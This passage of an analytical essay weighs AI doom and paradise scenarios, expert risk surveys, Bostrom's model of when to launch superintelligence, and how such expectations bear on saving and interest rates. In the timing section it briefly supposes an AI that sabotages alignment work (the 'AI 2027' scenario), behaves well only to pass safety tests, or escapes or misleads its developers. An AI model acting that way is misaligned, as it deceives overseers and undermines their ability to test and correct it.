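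For many years this would look like an ordinary future between doom and paradise, perhaps a prosperous one. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end with humanity permanently powerless, which would make it a slow form of doom.

Pensioners have political influence even though they do no paid work. But they can vote, and governments still depend on the people who count the votes. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of them are less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a solid democracy when it found oil. If oil states are the right comparison, countries should strengthen their institutions before AI does most of the work.

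### Futures worse than extinction

The claim that advanced AI ends in doom or paradise leaves out futures in which enormous numbers of beings suffer. Researchers call this risk an s-risk, short for suffering risk. An AI that was merely indifferent to people would probably kill or ignore them. Vast suffering would require something to keep many minds in existence and treat them terribly.

This could happen in several ways. An economy might run on digital minds that can suffer, even if no one wishes them harm. Two powerful AIs might each threaten to hurt whatever the other cares about, and one might carry out the threat. Or an AI with nearly the right goals might keep people alive but be wrong about what makes life worth living. The last two dangers depend on an AI caring about people to some extent, so partly solving the alignment problem could in theory be worse than not solving it at all.

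These futures probably don't form a third peak. Neglected digital minds might be anywhere from slightly miserable to in agony, which suggests a long tail of bad outcomes. A peak would need something that pushed suffering towards its maximum, such as an AI accidentally built to pursue the opposite of its intended goal.

Even a small chance of a future worse than extinction could matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, scored at 0, a 79% chance of a perfect future, scored at 100, and a 1% chance of a future worse than extinction. If that worst future scores −1,000, the average is 79 − 10 = 69. If it scores −10,000, the average is 79 − 100 = −21, which is worse than certain extinction. Nobody has a good way to estimate either the probability or the score of such a future.

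### How catastrophe might fail to happen

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask people who expect humanity to survive to explain how. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and the paper describes two main ways to reject each.

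The science might prove too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to threaten humanity, an outcome called a technical plateau. To keep people safe, the plateau would have to prevent more than superintelligence, because millions of AIs with roughly human abilities might also be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons.

In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. The authors think an accident might persuade them to, as the Hindenburg disaster put an end to airships. But small accidents, which are likely, are easy to dismiss, and accidents big enough to persuade everyone are much less likely. Even a high death toll doesn't always lead to a ban, since cars kill over a million people a year and are still legal.

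If AI does become extremely powerful, alignment might save humanity. It would be enough for the AI to have no reason to destroy people, even if it wasn't morally perfect. It might care only about mathematics, for example, or leave Earth. But an AI that left would be useless to the company that built it, so the company would build another that stayed.

The remaining possibility is oversight, where people reliably catch and disable dangerous AIs. This is difficult because oversight would have to keep working for a very long time. If it has a one in a thousand chance of failing in any year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is only 37% (0.999^1,000).

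Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail should put the chance of doom at 0.5^4, or about 6%. Getting it below 1% takes about 68% confidence in each layer, which is harder to justify for the later layers because they have to work in the hardest conditions. A person who gives alignment 50% and oversight only 10% would need about 85% confidence in each of the two plateaus to get below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident.

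Most of these stories don't end in paradise. Either plateau leaves a world without superintelligence, which could be good or bad depending on its politics. The paper also describes a kind of survival in which AIs run the planet and people live in something like a wildlife refuge. It counts a world as survival even if AIs hold political power, so long as people are free in their private lives, though someone who follows Ord might well call that an existential catastrophe.

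### The Dallas Fed's chart

In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, in which Wynne and Derr plotted American GDP per person since 1870 and extended it to 2050 along several hypothetical paths. In the two extreme paths, either machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, or they turn against people and humanity dies out.

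The central bank's chart includes a line for human extinction but gives no probability for it. Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. GDP per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity. They thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which comes to about 3% in total, or a few thousand dollars per person in 2050.

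They took that figure from the low end of a range estimated by Goldman Sachs economists, which goes up to 3 percentage points a year. The high end would make people about a third richer by the end of the decade, which is still far from the end of scarcity. But the long, steady trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the technologies behind it needed people to run them, and the extreme scenarios are about one that doesn't.

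### What AI researchers have answered

Several surveys have asked AI researchers what outcomes they expect from advanced AI. In a poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents gave a chance of about one in three that machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording of a question used in later surveys. Respondents assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good ("e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing"), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad ("e.g., human extinction"). In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median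 answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked the question again in late 2023. They contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and the average was 9%. Thirty-eight percent gave it at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Katja Grace ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on her methods, that the results were coming soon.

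In his asteroid essay, Tegmark cites a survey in which half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, probably the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10% among 162 people asked about humans failing to control AI. It was 5% among 149 others asked about AI advances in general, even though that broader question should cover at least as many ways for this to happen. The survey therefore gives Tegmark's claim some support, but only from the group with the higher median, and both groups were small.

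### Disagreement and two-peaked beliefs

Wide disagreement among experts doesn't show that any one of them thinks doom and paradise are both likely. If half of them put the chance of doom at 1% and the other half put it at 99%, the average is 50%, but each expert is almost sure of one future. A group in which everyone says 50% has the same average, but each member thinks the two futures are equally likely.

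Statisticians can tell the groups apart by splitting the total variation into two parts. Count doom as 1 and survival as 0. A person who gives doom a probability of p has an uncertainty, or variance, of p(1 − p), and the differences between people's answers add their own variance:

| Group | Uncertainty within each person | Disagreement between people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half say 1%, half say 99% | 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01 | 0.49² ≈ 0.24 | 0.25 |
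| Everyone says 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Murphy and colleagues split the variation in forecasts this way for their panel of 339 experts, using questions such as how many work hours AI would assist. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. The 49% doesn't show whether any expert's beliefs had two peaks, because a person whose beliefs have one broad peak is also very uncertain.

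A group can also look polarised because of how its members were chosen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 forecasters and experts selected because they disagreed about the danger. Their answers could help explain the disagreement, but they don't show how common each view is.

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That group could include someone who expects either doom or paradise and answers the five-way question with 45%, 3%, 2%, 5% and 45%. It could also include someone who answers 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, and so considers the middle outcome most likely. To count the people who expect one extreme or the other, a researcher would have to look at each person's answers.

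The 2016 medians also suggest that respondents didn't concentrate probability at the extremes, since "good" scored higher than "extremely good" and "bad" scored higher than "extremely bad". This is only weak evidence, because each median may come from a different person. The survey's categories don't correspond well to doom and paradise either. The "extremely good" category, described as "rapid growth in human flourishing", could include the past century, which was not paradise. Vast suffering and painless extinction both fall under "extremely bad", the lowest category.

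### What the experts expected in 2026

In April and May 2026, members of LEAP, Murphy and colleagues' ongoing monthly panel, judged how much AI would matter by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's experts on average gave a 35% chance that it would be a technology of the century, like electricity, a 24% chance that it would be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be as momentous as the rise of humans.

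Doom and paradise would presumably both fall in the top two categories, so the experts gave them a combined probability of at most 35% by 2040. But most of the chance of either extreme may lie after 2040, because the median expert expects AI that can outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work only around 2050, if at all.

The experts later forecast further ahead, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures in the table come from two reports, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

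| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

If AI advances rapidly, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice the recent rate. But most groups of forecasters expect average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only slightly, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances.

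This forecast combines a serious risk with a rather ordinary future. The chance of disaster is close to Hubinger's 10%, but it covers a much longer period and a disaster that could fall far short of extinction. If disaster is avoided, the forecast is for longer lives and more money, which is far from paradise. Some experts also expect politics to go badly. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

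The forecast about life satisfaction may be too cautious. Forecasters argued that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the figure, but AI as good as the best humans at everything might have far larger effects than either event.

### How far to trust the numbers

Small differences in how a question is worded can change forecasts a lot. In 2023 researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others were asked about every *occupation* and gave even odds only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower numbers.

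Forecasts also depend on who answers. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group that shares many views with the AI safety community gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Only 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave them at least a 10% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, since people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to become AI researchers.

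In AI Impacts' survey, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same figure as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people volunteered for the survey and pushed the numbers up, but it also means the figure probably doesn't reflect much expertise.

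Even the organizers of a carefully run panel can misdescribe what it measured. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would say this might still think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute corrected the wording.

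Surveys like these are good evidence that worry about AI extends beyond a few eccentrics and that specialists disagree widely. They can't show how large the risk is, because we still have no track record to check the answers against.

We can check the experts' shorter-term forecasts, though, and AI has beaten some of them. In 2025 the median member of LEAP gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2030. One surprise doesn't prove the panel wrong, since things with a 20% chance do happen, but the researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to need about 27 years to solve such problems. If experts tend to expect new abilities too late, they probably also underestimate how large AI's effects will be by 2040, but we would still know little about whether those effects would be good or bad.

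## When to build it, if it may kill or save everyone

People who agree on the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone can still disagree about how soon to build it if they have different people in mind. A sick 85-year-old probably won't live to see a superintelligence that arrives in fifteen years. A fifteen-year delay would matter little to someone due to be born in 2150, but that person would never be born if superintelligence wiped out humanity before then.

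Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked which launch date would be best for people alive today. He took a person-affecting view, which judges choices only by how they affect people who exist now.

### Surgery in place of roulette

Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe, while people will still die if they refuse to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will be dead within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during bypass surgery but will die of the disease without it.

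His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch goes well, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

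(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. This is the point where life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. If superintelligence extended the average to only 60 years, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%.

The general version is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 in the first case), and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the 97% limit rises to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%. So the result depends heavily on how much longer and better life would become, which nobody knows.

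### How long to wait

Waiting would also give researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people would keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 20% and the share is a tenth, a year's wait cuts the risk to 18% and raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But in his model each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. The two roughly cancel, so there is little point in waiting much longer. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait raises the chance of survival from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

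The exact formula for the best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 when a tenth goes each year). It gives eight months for an initial risk of 20% and 9.4 years for 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait. If 90% of the risk disappears each year, someone facing an initial risk of 50% should wait only 1.7 years, because the safety work is soon done. If only 0.1% disappears each year, they shouldn't wait at all, because they would probably die before the launch became much safer.

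The table shows how long it is best to wait in four of the models from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Model | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
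| And life afterwards twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| And extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years now, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching immediately and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. A better life after launch raises it, but only up to a point, because however good that life would be, people still want the best chance of reaching it.

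The last row allows for concave utility, meaning each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, an exponent taken from health economics research, so a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as valuable.

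That research is about lives of ordinary length, and applying it to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation. Under this function, a life 35 times as long is still about 14 times as valuable, which would justify a 93% risk of death if there were no discounting. But someone who prefers 40 certain years to a coin toss between 1,400 years and immediate death must value the longer life less than twice as much as the shorter one. This preference seems reasonable, and it would change Bostrom's results much more than his adjustment does.

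The simplest model also overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, starting now, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are fairly young. Using 0.8% in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to nearly 11 years. The right answer is somewhat shorter, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years rather than months. In the model that adds only a 3% discount rate, using 0.8% lengthens the wait from 2.6 years to about 13. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the wait grows only from zero to about two years, because people are then impatient for the better life, so waiting for it is a loss even when nobody dies.

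People of different ages should also want different launch dates. By the same formula, someone with five years to live should accept a launch at 65% risk if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects people to have with superintelligence, so in terms of survival, they lose almost nothing by waiting while they are young.

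Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, which would make the best launch date earlier. He answers the possible objection that someone who reaches seventy has had a full life and gains little from more of it by saying that people dislike extreme old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

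### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most about the safety of a superintelligence once they have one to study. In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months after the system is ready, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to about 14% after four months and about 10% a year later. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, because waiting longer adds too little safety.

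If people could also choose how quickly to reach that stage, they should often speed up. If the system would otherwise be ready in ten years, someone facing a 20% risk does best to have it ready immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 8.7 years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

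He also lets researchers test the system during the pause. Riskier systems are more likely to fail a test in this model, so the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This makes more sense than fixing a date in advance. But the tests in his model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and he assumes that a dangerous AI won't behave well just to pass.

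A more serious problem is that the model assumes a superintelligence poses no danger until people put it to general use. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, an AI called Agent-4 sabotages alignment work inside the company that built it. If a superintelligence could escape or mislead its developers while they were studying it, building it quickly would let them study it sooner but would also bring the danger sooner.

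The slogan's advice to pause is also harder to follow than its advice to hurry, because a company can hurry by itself but can pause only until its rivals catch up. Bostrom says any lead is now a few months, which may be less than the 1.3 years in his example. A company that expects it won't be able to pause later has a much weaker reason to hurry now.

### People who may never exist

The impersonal view is that choices should be judged by all the value they lead to, including the value of possible future people's lives. This leads to a very different answer, which is why Bostrom put safety ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste*.

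If a good future would last a billion years, delaying it by a year loses about a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. A one-point cut in risk would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

No one would wait that long, because humanity would face other dangers in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, balances those dangers against the danger from AI. Suppose other hazards have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more than 0.1 percentage points of AI risk, so the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait in Bostrom's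 simplest model is eight months.

At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years. Some of them might have lived for centuries if the launch had come early and gone well. Anyone who finds the impersonal view obviously right should be willing to defend the delay to these people, and anyone who finds the person-affecting view obviously right should be willing to defend accepting a 19% chance of ending humanity to save them.

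The impersonal view doesn't always favor a long wait. If other hazards had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, it would favor launching at an AI risk of about 9%. Binder also points out that a government afraid of losing a nuclear war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and so accept a larger AI risk. For example, such a government might launch if a safety technique cut the risk from 8% to 4%, when humanity would do better to wait for 1%. In that case, sharing safety research could make extinction more likely.

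Most people's views are probably somewhere between the two, since most people care more about those alive now but would still be sorry if humanity ended. A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people should wait if they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait goes from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk is about 6% instead of 19%, and people can still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. This may be the most damaging result for anyone who uses Bostrom's paper to argue for speed, because even a little concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait.

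### How much risk wealth is worth

The economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice about economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarizes it, AI makes the economy grow faster but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction, and a planner decides how many years to run it. The best number of years depends very strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

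Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times a year's income. Another year of AI raises their income by 10%, while the 1% risk of death is an expected loss worth 6% of their income, so they should run it. As they get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth a larger multiple of their income. They should stop when that multiple reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

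With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, they should stop after 40 years. By then incomes are about 55 times as high, and the chance that everyone has died is 33%. With the same technology but a utility function that approaches a ceiling (a constant minus 1/c, where c is income), they should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes are up by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

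In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that safety can be a luxury good, so a rich society may do best to slow its own growth to protect lives. But the 2024 paper finds that people should tolerate far more total risk if AI lowers death rates. Extra income is worth less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years they risk losing. So someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should be much more cautious than someone who expects it to end ageing, even if both put the chance of extinction at 10%.

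### Operating on everyone

The surgery analogy leaves out the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is "infuriated" by Bostrom's paper, although he ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban.

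In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the analysis lets a utilitarian planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final choice but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the real decision about AI will probably come from a process far from morally ideal.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy still fails because a heart patient risks only their own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including those of healthy children and people who had refused. Häggström's proposal has the same problem, since a surgeon may not operate on patients who refuse just because most of the ward agreed. A majority vote would still be much better than a decision by a few companies.

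Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Kulveit adds that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom responds to each of these. He expects concern for relatives to come out roughly even, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He says AI could help people understand the world, most of which they don't understand now. He agrees that a full analysis should include the wish for humanity to continue, and says he left it for possible future work.

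The answer about relatives works only for relatives who are already alive. A couple who hope to have children in ten years, or who want there to be people in 2200, have no similar reason to hurry. Even a person-affecting view could count these wishes, because existing people hold them, and judging by the reader's calculation about giving up a tenth of life expectancy, they might matter a great deal.

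Oliver Habryka, another commenter, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have bet everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He thinks ignoring future people is so clearly wrong that the paper should have said so prominently. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it may be part of a more complex view. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared about everyone who might ever live.

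Both can be right about that, because caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. Häggström calls Bostrom's stated focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him disown the conclusion whenever it upsets anyone. That seems unfair, since the paper's subtitle includes the words "Existing People". But Bostrom also ends the paper by calling surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count, and far more people will see the analogy than the calculations.

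### A patient who fears the cure

In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, the economist James D. Miller describes being in a situation close to the one Bostrom imagines. He had a stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, and now lives with constant pain. Without treatment, his risk of another stroke is a few percent a year. Radiation might lower that risk over several years or do nothing, and surgery would be extremely risky.

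Miller calls himself a doomer. He thinks that building an AI much smarter than people, before anyone knows how to align it, would probably lead to extinction or something worse. But AI may also be his only way to regain his health. He fears another stroke more than death, because it might leave him conscious and in pain but unable to move or speak. He therefore has a strong self-interested reason to want superintelligence soon. He opposes AI progress anyway, which fits Häggström's point that people want more than long and healthy lives for themselves.

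Miller's doctors disagree about what he should do, and he leans towards doing nothing because of his beliefs about AI. If AI kills everyone, a risky treatment will have brought him little benefit. If AI transforms medicine within a few years, he can have a much safer treatment if he waits.

Going without treatment may be the worse choice if AI neither kills Miller nor cures him for a long time. If his yearly risk of a stroke is 3% (he says only "a few percent"), his risk over ten years without treatment is about 26%. His decision is still sensible, given the conflicting medical advice and the dangers of treatment. But it depends on how likely he thinks a decade with neither doom nor rescue is, as well as on the chances of each.

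### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

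This is close to the kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive, in which a leading developer uses up some of its lead. It needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He worries more about pauses that governments impose, which might move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become permanent. A pause might also come so early that there is nothing useful to do during it, and people would then refuse to pause again when it mattered.

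Anthropic's delay is unlikely to do any of this harm, but it may also do little good. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

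People also lose little from a delay that short. In Bostrom's simplest model, waiting two and a half days takes away about one part in 6,000 of their expected future. The delay therefore benefits people alive today if six weeks of extra work lower the chance of catastrophe by just 0.02 percentage points. If future generations count too, an even smaller reduction is enough.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its plan for putting off superintelligence until 2040 would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would make it harder for one group to rule everyone else, but more companies and countries would have to agree to each pause. The project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, and that this would take little time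 to set up.

A person can support a delay that long without caring about future generations. For someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects safety work to remove a tenth of it each year, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest model is 9.4 years. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as the group expects, the best launch date would be in 2039.

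## Saving money when both extremes make savings useless

Even if superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2039, it will come before most people working today retire. Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, that two prominent pessimists about AI were not saving for retirement. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on the money, if people were still around.

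Elon Musk, who expects abundance for everyone, gave the same advice a few months later for the opposite reason. He said on a podcast in January that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

Savings are useless to people who are dead or who can already have anything they want. So someone deciding how much to save can use the combined chance of doom or paradise, without knowing which is likelier.

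### Why the answer is rarely zero

Suppose a person has an income of 100 now and nothing later, and savings earn no interest. Their well-being in each period is the logarithm of what they spend. If q is the chance that money will matter later, they should choose their savings, s, to make this as large as possible:

ln(100 − s) + q × ln(s)

The best amount to save is s = 100q / (1 + q), where q is the chance that later money matters. If it is certain to matter, the best amount is 50. If there is a 20% chance of doom and a 30% chance of abundance, q is 50% and the best amount is about 33, which leaves 67 to spend now. An extra dollar later would then do twice as much good as an extra dollar now, but only half the time, so moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing.

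| Chance that later money matters | Best amount to save out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 90% | 47 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 20% | 17 |
| 1% | 1 |

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction and expects no paradise should save 47 instead of 50. Few people plan for retirement precisely enough to notice the difference.

The best amount to save never reaches zero because the logarithm makes having nothing to spend infinitely bad. But if the person will later receive a state pension of 20, they should save 40 when money is certain to matter, 20 when there is an even chance it will, and nothing when the chance is 20% or lower. So for someone as pessimistic as Soares, not saving may be sensible. Many people dread poverty more than a logarithm implies, though. If well-being is −1/c, where c is spending, the person with even odds and no pension should save 41.

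The example also includes only one decision, while real people decide again every year. They can save more if the danger seems to pass, although they will have missed some years of investment growth. They may also need savings long before they retire, for instance if they lose their job. Their decision should depend on the chance of an extreme outcome before they need the money, which for a 60-year-old may be much lower than their p(doom).

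### Abundance with owners

Musk's advice depends on everyone getting a share of the abundance. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a future in which automation moves income from workers to the people who control AI, and each household's share depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Capital is then worth more after the transition than before, and people have a reason to save more.

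A higher return wouldn't change the answers in the simple example. Each dollar saved would buy more later, but the person would need to save fewer dollars, and with logarithmic utility and no pension the two effects cancel. Losing one's wages makes the difference. Someone who expects to earn 100 now and 100 later doesn't need to save. If there is a 20% chance that they will lose their job to machines and have only their savings to live on, they should save 27.

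In the first example, if half of the abundant futures are abundant only for people who own something, the chance that later money matters rises from 50% to 65%, and the best amount to save rises from 33 to 39. This assumes that whoever is in power after the transition still honours today's shares and bank accounts, though a dictator or an AI that had seized control might not.

The economist Allison Schrager is also optimistic about AI. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) writes that AI could make Americans richer and healthier but can't suspend the basic laws of economics. She has bet on AI by owning shares in an index fund, which holds a small piece of many companies. That is a better response to optimism than Musk's, because her shares should gain if AI makes companies much more profitable, and she will still have savings if AI disappoints.

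Musk also has enough money to be wrong about this, but most of his listeners don't. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey which found that only 55% of American adults had saved three months' expenses for an emergency. Someone who saves will have missed a few holidays if abundance comes, but someone who doesn't save may be poor for twenty years if it never comes.

### What lenders would want

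Savings are also the money that other people borrow. If enough people saved less because they expected doom or paradise, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract what was left. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both extremes should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting inflation. The simplest version of their argument is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

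r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is fairly normal. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for AI that goes well, gives 31%. By the same formula, a 10% chance of extinction each year would add about 10 percentage points to the interest rate.

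Much smaller fears should also raise interest rates. A lender who thinks there is a 50% chance that repayment will be useless wants about twice as much back, which adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to the rate on a 20-year loan.

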